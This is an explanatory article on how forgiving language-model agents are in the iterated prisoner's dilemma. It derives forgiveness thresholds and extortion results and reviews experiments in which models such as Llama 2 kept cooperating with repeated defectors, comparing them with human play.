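# Excess forgiveness of language-model agents toward repeated defectors

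## Repeated dilemmas and what it means to forgive

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, every round, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists and biologists use the game as the standard model of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who defect. In recent years researchers have also tested large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the game, because companies increasingly use these models as agents that deal with the same partners repeatedly. Some of these models keep cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting.

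The six rounds below show how much a player can lose this way. One player cooperates throughout, and the partner defects every second round (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's move | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| Partner's move | C | D | C | D | C | D | |
| Cooperator's points | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
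| Partner's points | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 24 |

If the partner had cooperated every time, each side would have ended with 18 points. The three defections gave the partner 6 more points and the cooperator 9 fewer. Because the cooperator never responds to defection, the partner has no reason to stop. It would do even better by defecting in all six rounds, which would give it 30 points and the cooperator none.

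Forgiveness here means cooperating in the round after a partner defects. It is excessive when it is so frequent that the partner earns more by defecting repeatedly than by always cooperating. The threshold depends on the payoffs and the partner's pattern of defection, and a player who forgives every time is well above it.

### The payoffs and the end of the game

Four letters stand for the points a player can receive. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. S, traditionally called the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2018, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*). The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which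 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980.

With these payoffs, defection is the better choice in a single round because it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points each per round, which is still less than they would get by cooperating.

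Repetition changes the calculation, but only if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose they know that the game has ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds to influence, so both should defect. But then nothing done in the ninth can affect the tenth, so both should defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

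Now suppose instead that the game ends after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout against this partner is worth 3/w points in expectation. Defecting from the start is worth 5 points now and 1 point in each of the later rounds, of which there are (1 − w)/w on average. Cooperation is at least as good when

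3/w ≥ 5 + (1 − w)/w, which simplifies to w ≤ 1/2.

Cooperation with a milder partner requires a game that is likely to last longer, even if the partner still punishes every defection. If the partner answers each defection with just one defection, the tempting deviation is to defect once and then return to cooperating. This earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, and the second round happens only with probability 1 − w. Cooperation therefore holds if 5 ≤ 3 + 3(1 − w), so w can be at most 1/3.

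Language models do not follow the textbook closely on this point. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another and told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round. GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

### Seven strategies in one notation

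A player's rule can be complicated, but many well-known rules depend only on the last round. These are called memory-one strategies, and five probabilities describe each one completely: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's own move comes first in each pair, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected. The five probabilities are written as a vector (first; CC, CD, DC, DD). Pal and colleagues give the following seven strategies in this form.

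| Strategy | Vector | Rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate whatever happens |
| Always defect | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1; 1, q, 1, q) | As tit-for-tat, but cooperate after a defection with some small probability q |
| Grim trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good |
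| Win-stay lose-shift | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, otherwise switch |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Defect only after cooperating with a defector |

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament, but it handles mistakes badly. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, and the two then take turns defecting for the rest of the game, averaging 2.5 points a round each. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle when one of the players eventually lets a defection pass. Two players using win-stay lose-shift recover faster, because they both defect in the round after the mistake and then return to cooperating. Some forgiveness is therefore useful protection against mistakes, and it becomes a problem only when the partner's defections are not mistakes.

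In the table, q is the forgiveness rate, the probability that a player cooperates in the round after the other player defected. The first four strategies each have a fixed q. Hilbe and colleagues call such rules reactive because they depend on the other player's last move and not on the player's own. Always cooperate has q = 1, always defect and tit-for-tat have q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat lies in between.

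Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver have no single q. Both defect after CD and cooperate after DD, so how forgiving they look depends on the opponent, even though their rules stay the same. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver cooperates and gets nothing, then defects, then cooperates again, so it forgives every second defection (q = 1/2). Against a partner that cooperates first and then defects every second round, Forgiver is cooperating each time the partner defects and always defects in the next round, so q is 0.

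### How a language model plays

A language model keeps no record of the game by itself, so in every round the experimenters' program sends it the rules, the payoffs, some account of the earlier rounds and a request for one move. The program reads the move from the reply, calculates the points and adds the result to the account for the next round. The opponent may be another language model, but many experiments use a fixed opponent, a few lines of code that follow the same rule throughout the game.

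*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) includes its prompts in full. The fixed part of the prompt named the two actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", listed the points for all four combinations, gave the number of rounds as 100 and stated the aim of collecting as many points as possible in the long run. The other part was updated each round with recent moves and points, followed by running totals for both sides. The model had to return an action and a reason in a set format. Its opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 (70B), Llama 3 (70B) and GPT-3.5 Turbo each played 100 games at every probability tested.

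Small choices in the prompt matter. Before the main runs, Fontana and colleagues tested the models on the rules, on who had done what in which round and on the current score, and the models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. An earlier version of the prompt left out the running totals, and Llama 2 then did much worse on questions that required adding up. The researchers also limited the history to the last ten rounds, because Llama 2, when given the full history, drifted back to cooperating with an opponent that never cooperated. A model's move thus depends on how the prompt presents the game, and a model that misreads the prompt can appear generous.

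Pal and colleagues took a different route for most of their work. They called the two actions L and R, avoided any wording that would give the game away, and asked about each situation separately: what to do in the first round, and what to do if the last round had gone one of the four possible ways. Each question went to each model 50 times, and the share of cooperative answers gives the model's vector directly. Llama 3.3, for example, cooperated 13 times out of 50 after CD and 28 times out of 50 after DD, which makes (1; 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) its estimated strategy. The attraction of this method is that one can compute how the vector would fare against any opponent. Its weakness is that the model sees one past round and never a long run of defections, so it has no chance to notice that a partner is doing it on purpose. (The same researchers ran a variant with two past rounds, which goes a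 little way towards meeting this.)

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models by having them play whole repeated games. It compares small instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, with small reasoning models, which reason at length first. For both kinds, the program kept only the final C or D of each reply.

### Measures of forgiveness

These studies use several measures of forgiveness. The simplest is the forgiveness rate q, the share of rounds following an opponent's defection in which the player cooperates.

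Fontana and colleagues use a pair of scores instead:

Forgiving = forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties)

Retaliatory = reactions / provocations

A penalty occurs when the opponent defects, then offers peace by cooperating, but the player keeps defecting. A provocation is an "uncalled" defection, meaning that the opponent defects in the first round or right after the player cooperated. A reaction is a defection by the player immediately after a provocation.

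The paper never defines a forgiven defection. The discussion below infers a definition that makes sense of the score: a defection is forgiven if the player either cooperates in the very next round or returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent has done so. The first condition alone cannot be quite right, because the paper cites tit-for-tat as both forgiving and retaliatory, and tit-for-tat never cooperates in the round right after a defection.

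Jung and colleagues measure the drop in cooperation after exploitation as the player's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation (CC) minus its rate after it cooperates and the other player defects (CD). Tit-for-tat scores 1 and always cooperate scores 0. A negative value means the player cooperates more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

These can differ widely, as a hypothetical ten-round game shows. The opponent is a periodic defector, a program that defects once every three rounds whatever the other side does.

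| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |

The opponent defects in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The model cooperates straight after the defections in rounds 2 and 8 but not after the one in round 5, so q is 2/3.

For the Forgiving score, two of the opponent's three defections count as forgiven. The model is penalized twice, in rounds 7 and 8, for continuing to defect just after the opponent cooperated, so the score is 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4. For the Retaliatory score, the opponent's defections in rounds 2 and 5 count as provocations because each followed a cooperative move by the model. The defection in round 8 did not, so it is excluded. The model reacts to one of the two provocations, which gives 0.5.

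Four rounds of mutual cooperation (rounds 1, 3, 4 and 9) are followed by another round, and the model cooperates after three of them, a rate of 0.75. Round 5 is the only round in which the model cooperates and the other player defects. The model defects in round 6, so its cooperation rate after such a round is 0. The drop is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75.

Running three of the named strategies against the same opponent gives something to compare with.

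| Player | Forgiveness rate q | Forgiving | Retaliatory | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The invented model | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The invented model is lenient as measured by q, since it forgave two of three defections, but it is a fairly firm reciprocator as measured by the drop. Both figures are correct. The model had also defected in the two rounds it forgave, so it had not lost out, and it retaliated the one time the opponent took advantage of its cooperation. The forgiveness rate pools these two situations, while the drop uses only the second. Some real models also treat the two situations differently. In the baseline experiment of Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 never cooperated after CD and always cooperated after DD, 50 times out of 50, so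 their q depends on how the opponent plays.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, on the other hand, get the same q, the same Retaliatory score and the same drop, although tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after a single round and grim trigger never does. Only the Forgiving score separates them, because it measures willingness to cooperate again with a partner who has stopped defecting rather than tolerance of one who hasn't.

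The drop has a limitation too, since it does not measure how often a player cooperates overall. A player who cooperates at random in one round out of ten has a drop of about 0, the same as a player who always cooperates. A low drop shows that exploitation does not change how often the player cooperates, but we also need the overall cooperation rate to know whether there is much cooperation to exploit.

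The profit of a partner who plans to defect again depends on how often the player cooperates on the next move. A reactive player cooperates with probability q after a defection, so the partner's profit can be calculated directly from q.

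## How periodic defection profits from forgiveness

The main reason to forgive is that a single mistake sets two tit-for-tat players retaliating in alternate rounds until another mistake occurs. The second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation, so over a long game the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD occur equally often. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, this holds for any error rate above 0 and below 1/2, so in the long run rare mistakes lower scores as much as frequent ones.

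Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, proposed adding some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat. If both players use generous tit-for-tat and forgive each defection with probability q, a mistake leads to an average of (1 − q)/q retaliations before one of them forgives. That is nine retaliations at q = 0.1 and two at q = 1/3. When one move in 100 goes wrong, two players with q = 1/3 average about 2.97 points a round, slightly less than the 2.99 that two players average if they always try to cooperate.

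When both partners mean well, more forgiveness is better, and rare errors alone are no reason to set q below 1. Very frequent errors are a reason, because if half of a partner's moves are wrong, its moves carry no information about its intentions and the best reply is to defect. The upper limit on forgiveness comes from partners who defect on purpose.

### Where forgiveness becomes excessive

Suppose a player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. The scores below show how much the partner can earn by defecting, averaged per round over a long game. A partner who always cooperates earns 3.

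A partner who always defects meets cooperation with probability q in every round after the first. It gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 point otherwise, so it averages

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q,

which is more than 3 only if q is above 1/2.

Now let the partner defect once every k rounds, with k at least 2. In the round of the defection the player is still cooperating, because the partner cooperated in the round before, so the partner gets 5. In the next round the partner cooperates, and it gets 3 points if the player forgives and nothing if the player retaliates, or 3q on average. Both cooperate in the other k − 2 rounds. The total for the cycle is 5 + 3q + 3(k − 2), and dividing by k gives

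3 + (3q − 1)/k.

This is more than 3 when q is above 1/3. The spacing k affects the size of the profit but not whether there is one.

When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, only the periodic defector profits. At q = 0.4, an alternator earns 3.1 points a round and a partner who always defects earns 2.6. An experiment that used only the constant defector would not reveal that this player forgives too much. The periodic defector does better because it cooperates again after each defection, so the player is fully cooperative by the time it next defects.

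More elaborate patterns of defection don't help the partner. The player reacts only to the partner's last move, so the partner needs just one best move after cooperating and one after defecting. This leaves three candidates: always cooperate, always defect, and alternate. Alternating is best for q between 1/3 and 3/5, and always defecting is best above 3/5. If q is 1/3 or less, no partner can average more than 3.

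The table gives both sides' scores for three forgiveness rates.

| Forgiveness rate q | Player against alternator | Alternator | Player against always defect | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

At q = 1/3 the alternator gains nothing by defecting, but the player still scores 0.83 points a round less than under mutual cooperation. Staying within the limit removes the partner's reason to defect but does not protect the player if the partner defects anyway.

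### The generosity bound

For any payoffs, the same steps give the two thresholds as 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) for periodic defection and (R − P)/(T − P) for constant defection. A player who wants to be safe from both has to stay at or below the smaller one:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

This is the classic bound for generous tit-for-tat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Molander. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3. (The encyclopedia's text puts the figure at 25%, but its own formula gives 1/3.)

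*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) also gives 1/3, citing 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Grim repeated their simulation with 121 rules, which differed in how often they cooperated after cooperation and after defection (q), in steps of 0.1. Every rule was subject to error, and rules that scored well became more common. Near-constant defectors spread first, then a near copy of tit-for-tat all but eliminated them by the 250th generation. More forgiving rules then took over, with q at 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The process stopped there, and the next step, 0.4, would have exceeded the 1/3 limit.

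The bound applies to a single pair of players, though, and more forgiveness than the bound allows can succeed in a population. When Grim placed players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the best forgiveness rate was about 2/3. A constant defector earns 3.67 points a round against a player that forgives at that rate. Presumably the forgiving players did well anyway because their neighbours were mostly forgiving too.

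The gap between the two thresholds also depends on the payoffs, and it disappears when T + S = R + P. This is the case in the donation game that Hilbe and colleagues use, where a cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Both thresholds are then 1 − c/b, so if the benefit is three times the cost, a player can forgive two defections in three without rewarding either kind of defector. Periodic defection is the more sensitive test only when T + S is larger than R + P, as it is with the usual payoffs (5 versus 4).

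Shorter games also lower the threshold for periodic defection. If the game ends after each round with probability w, the partner may collect its 5 points and never face retaliation, so the threshold falls to 1 − 2/(3(1 − w)). This is about 0.26 for games that last ten rounds on average and zero at w = 1/3, which matches the earlier limit for one-for-one retaliation.

Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested whether people notice when defection is more profitable. Forty-one young people in West Germany played for money against a computer program that copied their last move with a probability of either 5/8 or 7/8 and otherwise did the opposite. With the payoffs used, constant cooperation was the best reply if the probability was above 11/16, and constant defection was best if it was below. Subjects cooperated in 48% of rounds against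 the 7/8 program and in 30% against the 5/8 program. Their play was far from optimal, but it shifted in the right direction even though they didn't know the rule. A hint that the program might be reacting to their moves made them cooperate more, even when defection was the better choice.

### Players who look further back

A player may judge its partner by more than the last round. Suppose it keeps cooperating as long as the partner has defected in fewer than 30% of all rounds so far, which is close to the tolerance that Fontana and colleagues measured in Llama 2. A partner that defects every fourth round never exceeds 25%, so the player never retaliates. The partner earns (3 + 3 + 3 + 5)/4 = 3.5 points a round, and the player earns (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25. If the partner defected every round, the player would stop cooperating almost at once, as a firm reciprocator would, and both would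 earn about 1 point a round.

Strategies that also depend on the player's own last move, such as win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, can work better. Against either one, a partner who always defects alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. An alternator does worse, averaging 2.5 against Forgiver and 2.25 against win-stay lose-shift. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 answered as these strategies would after CD and DD, so a constant defector should average no more than 3 against them if they play as they answered. The player gets only half a point a round from a constant defector, but these strategies cope well with errors. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a version of the game in which players take turns to move and sometimes err, and concluded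 that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable even when exploiters are present.

### Extortion

A periodic defector ignores what the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a more sophisticated exploiter that reacts to every move. An extortion strategy is a memory-one strategy that enforces the equation

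s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P), with χ > 1,

where s₁ is the extortioner's average score, s₂ is the other player's, and χ is the extortion factor. Call a player's points above P its surplus. With χ = 2, the extortioner's surplus is always twice the other player's, whatever the other player does.

One side can enforce this alone. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) uses Extort-2 as its example. After the first move, its probabilities of cooperating are (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). Each probability equals 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus (s − 2t)/18, where s is the extortioner's surplus in the last round and t is the other player's.

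| Last round | Start | Own surplus | Other's surplus | Own minus twice other's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 − 2/18 = 8/9 |
| CD | 1 | −1 | 4 | −9 | 1 − 9/18 = 1/2 |
| DC | 0 | 4 | −1 | 6 | 0 + 6/18 = 1/3 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the average of the "start" column is the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperated. The average of the last column is the same share, counted one round later. The two averages are therefore equal, so the adjustments between them average zero. This gives the equation, in which the extortioner's surplus minus twice the other player's surplus averages zero.

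The other player can still decide how large the total payoff is. Press and Dyson show that both scores are highest when the other player cooperates every time. With the usual payoffs, the extortioner then gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the other player gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). For χ = 2 these are 3.5 and 2.25, and for χ = 3 they are 3.73 and 1.91. As χ grows, the other player's score approaches 1, which it could get by always defecting, so an extortioner with a very large χ gives the other player little reason to cooperate.

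### The best reply depends on the partner

Against a player who always cooperates, Extort-2 defects in a quarter of all rounds, so it produces the same scores as a partner who defects every fourth round. But the two call for opposite replies, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the player's score first and the partner's second.

| Partner | Player always cooperates | Player forgives with q = 1/3 | Player uses tit-for-tat | Player always defects |
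|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects every fourth round | 2.25 / 3.50 | 2.58 / 3.00 | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.00 / 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Extort-2 | 2.25 / 3.50 | 1.85 / 2.71 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The player can't change a fixed schedule, so each round is a one-off dilemma and the best reply is to defect every time. Even tit-for-tat is too cooperative against such a schedule, although it takes away the partner's profit. The best reply to a reciprocator is to cooperate, as long as the game is likely to continue.

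The best reply to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate every time, even though the extortioner gains more from it. Tit-for-tat does badly against Extort-2 because it equalizes the two scores, while Extort-2 keeps its surplus over the mutual-defection score twice as large as its opponent's. Both conditions hold only when each player scores 1, so the game ends in permanent mutual defection. A player who cooperates unconditionally has an excessive forgiveness rate by the definition used here, but it earns more than twice as much as tit-for-tat against Extort-2, so cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting is not always a mistake if the aim is to collect points.

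The argument changes if the extortioner can adapt. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing loses the player points now, but it may push the extortioner to a fairer χ. A player with q = 1/3 has some leverage, since Extort-2 gets only 2.71 from it and would get 3 by cooperating. If the extortioner never changes its rule, refusing only loses points. Hilbe and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated two populations evolving at different speeds. The slower population learned to extort the faster one and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average.

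An exploitative strategy's overall score depends on how many opponents tolerate it. In a tournament of 204 programs, Knight and colleagues found that Extort-2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but came 200th in points per round. The alternator was 179th and always defect 203rd, while tit-for-tat was 69th. Two extortion strategies that play each other end in mutual defection, and Adami and Hintze (2013) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that such strategies are therefore unstable in an evolving population. People can be more tolerant of extortion. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

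To choose the right reply, a player first has to find out what kind of partner it has, and this takes some retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adaptive Pavlov, a program that won a tournament modelled on Axelrod's in the mid-2000s. It played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the responses to identify its opponent, and then switched to the best reply it knew. Retaliation would also help to distinguish the two exploiters in the table, because a partner that defects on a schedule carries on as before, while Extort-2 becomes much less likely to cooperate. A player who always cooperates gets the same proportion of defections from both, so it has much less evidence to tell them apart.

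## The view that language models forgive too much

With the usual payoffs, if a player forgives more than a third of defections, a partner profits by defecting occasionally. On one view of the experiments, language models tend to forgive more than that, and more than people would in the same position. The main evidence is a study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 by Fontana and colleagues, circulated in 2024 and published in June 2025.

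Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds, tested beforehand whether the models understood the rules, and assigned them no personalities. Most earlier experiments lasted only a few rounds and assumed that the model understood the rules. Many also assigned it a personality, such as altruistic or selfish, that largely determined how it played. So when a model in the Fontana study tolerated defection, the prompt had not told it to be kind, and it could usually report the payoffs and the history correctly.

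### Three models against random opponents

In these games the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability α, so it always defected at α = 0 and always cooperated at α = 1.

Llama 2 (70B) almost never cooperated when α was 0.4 or lower. Above that, its cooperation rose in an S-shaped curve, fastest between α = 0.6 and α = 0.7. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that defected more than half the time, and it didn't always cooperate even when the opponent never defected. Llama 3 (70B) cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every α below 1, and in nearly all of them at α = 1.

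These rates alone don't show how a model reacts to a defection. Tit-for-tat never cooperates in the round after a defection, yet it would cooperate in 80% of rounds against an opponent with α = 0.8, because it copies a player that mostly cooperates. Fontana and colleagues therefore estimated which known strategy best accounted for each model's moves. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to grim trigger against opponents that mostly defected, and to the always-cooperate strategy against opponents that mostly cooperated. The estimates place the change just above α = 0.6. In their discussion, the researchers describe Llama 2's switch as abrupt and place it where the opponent defects in fewer than 30% of rounds. Tit-for-tat was not a good match for any of the models at any α.

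The behavioural scores support this. When the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and seldom retaliated. Their lack of retaliation makes them lenient rather than reciprocal, since tit-for-tat also counts as forgiving by this measure. None of the three models, in any condition, combined forgiveness, retaliation and a reluctance to defect first, which together helped tit-for-tat succeed in Axelrod's tournament.

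Llama 3 resembled grim trigger at every α. Against an opponent with α = 0.9, a grim-trigger player sees its first defection after ten rounds on average, then defects for the remaining ninety. This would explain why Llama 3 cooperated so little with opponents that nearly always cooperated.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. They could do this only for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, because the service they used had stopped offering Llama 2 in May 2024. The curves at different temperatures correlated at 0.97 or higher, but GPT-3.5's response became more S-shaped at the lowest temperature, so part of its gradual change may have been noise.

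### What the tolerance costs

The payoffs in the prompt were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against an opponent with α = 0.7, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points in 70% of rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 2.1. The opponent gets 3 points in 70% of rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.6. Both would average 3 if the opponent never defected.

A model that cooperates in only some rounds gives away less. If it cooperates in a share c of all rounds, the opponent averages

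(1 − α) + c(4 − α),

and this is more than 3 when c is above (2 + α)/(4 − α). The table gives that break-even rate in its last column.

| Opponent's α | Player who always cooperates | Its opponent | Player who always defects | Cooperation rate above which the opponent profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 94% |

Llama 2 may not have reached 82% at α = 0.7, since its curve was steepest just before that point and was probably still rising. The opponent could therefore have earned at most 3.6. Whether opponents with α of 0.8 or 0.9 came out ahead depends on how close Llama 2 came to full cooperation, because the break-even rate rises as defections become rarer.

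The table also shows that defecting in every round earns the most, as it does against any partner that does not react. By that standard, Llama 3 played better than Llama 2. But at the start a model has no evidence that its opponent is a random program, and early cooperation is a reasonable way to find out. Cooperation that continues for 100 rounds is harder to defend when the opponent responds the same way to retaliation and forgiveness.

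GPT-3.5's continued cooperation with hostile opponents is a different and smaller mistake. Against an opponent that always defected, it eventually cooperated in about 20% of rounds. At that rate it averages 0.8 points per round, where always defecting would give it 1, and the opponent averages 1.8. The opponent gains from this cooperation but still earns much less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, so GPT-3.5's behavior does not count as excess forgiveness.

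### Llama 2 with the whole history

The study's clearest example of excess forgiveness comes from a preliminary test. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play an opponent that always defected, and they varied how many past rounds the prompt listed. They reasoned that once a model has seen enough rounds to recognize such an opponent, defection is the only logical answer.

Llama 2 started out cooperating and moved to steady defection after roughly 5 to 10 rounds, whether the prompt listed the whole game or only the last ten rounds. With the ten-round history it kept defecting until the end, but with the full history its cooperation soon began to rise again, and after about round 50 it was cooperating fully with an opponent that had never cooperated.

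If Llama 2 cooperated in all of the last 50 rounds, the opponent scored 250 points in them and Llama 2 scored none. The opponent also scored at least 1 point in each of the first 50 rounds, so its total was at least 300, which is what it would have scored from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation.

Fontana and colleagues suggest two causes that may have acted together. Llama 2 may favour anything positive, and so favour cooperation over defection, and it may be bad at drawing practical conclusions from long prompts. The second cause would make the result a reading failure rather than evidence of a forgiving disposition. But the final version of the prompt included running totals, so if the researchers used it in these runs, Llama 2 did not have to work out the opponent's record from a long list. The cause hardly matters to someone deploying such a model, because a partner could exploit it either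 way.

By contrast, Llama 3 kept defecting when it saw the full history. GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly than Llama 2, but the length of the history made no real difference to it.

The main experiment used the ten-round window, which made Llama 2 firm with constant defectors. An agent with a complete record of a long relationship might have been more forgiving than the response curves show. But the same test also weakens some of the earlier evidence that models are generous. Llama 2 needed 5 to 10 rounds to turn against a constant defector, and according to Fontana and colleagues, earlier experiments had lasted no longer than that, so they may have recorded only the trusting start of the game.

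The study supports a narrower claim than the view needs. Llama 2 forgave occasional defectors and, with a short memory, punished frequent ones. GPT-3.5 did much the same, though less sharply. Llama 3, the newer of the two Meta models, forgave almost no one, so the study gives no reason to expect later models to forgive more. All three models are now several generations old. The experiment also used only one set of payoffs, and its opponents played at random, so they could not respond to a lenient model by defecting more often.

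### How forgiving people are

The second half of the view is that models forgive more than people do. Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were consistently more cooperative than humans. They tested the models against programs that played randomly, but took their human data from published experiments in which people played other people.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports one of those experiments, with 266 students at New York University. After every round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued, with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played between 23 and 77 games in a session, changing partners after each game. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, and points converted into money. The other payoffs stayed the same: 50 for defecting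 on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector.

The last two columns of the table give the estimated share of students who used each strategy late in the session, when they had plenty of experience.

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in all games | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
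| 1/2 | 32 | 28% | 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 40% | 18% | 78% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 41% | 35% | 53% | 38% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 22% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 26% | 59% | 11% | 33% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 56% | 76% | 0% | 56% |

Cooperation ranged from 10% to 76% among students at the same university playing versions of the same game, so there is no single human rate for a model to exceed. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fall between the versions with 32 and 40 points for mutual cooperation, because the payoff for mutual cooperation is exactly halfway between those for mutual defection and temptation. In the games with the higher chance of continuing, human cooperation changes most between those two versions, from 20% to 59%. A game of 100 rounds leaves much more time for players to benefit from cooperation than any of these games, which lasted about two or four rounds on average. A later survey,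 *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled data from many such experiments and found that people are more likely to cooperate when the payoffs and the expected length of the game allow two self-interested players to sustain cooperation.

People's cooperation also changed with experience, falling from 28% in the first game to 10% overall in the least favourable version and rising from 56% to 76% in the most favourable. A language model in these experiments starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so a person's first game is arguably the closer match.

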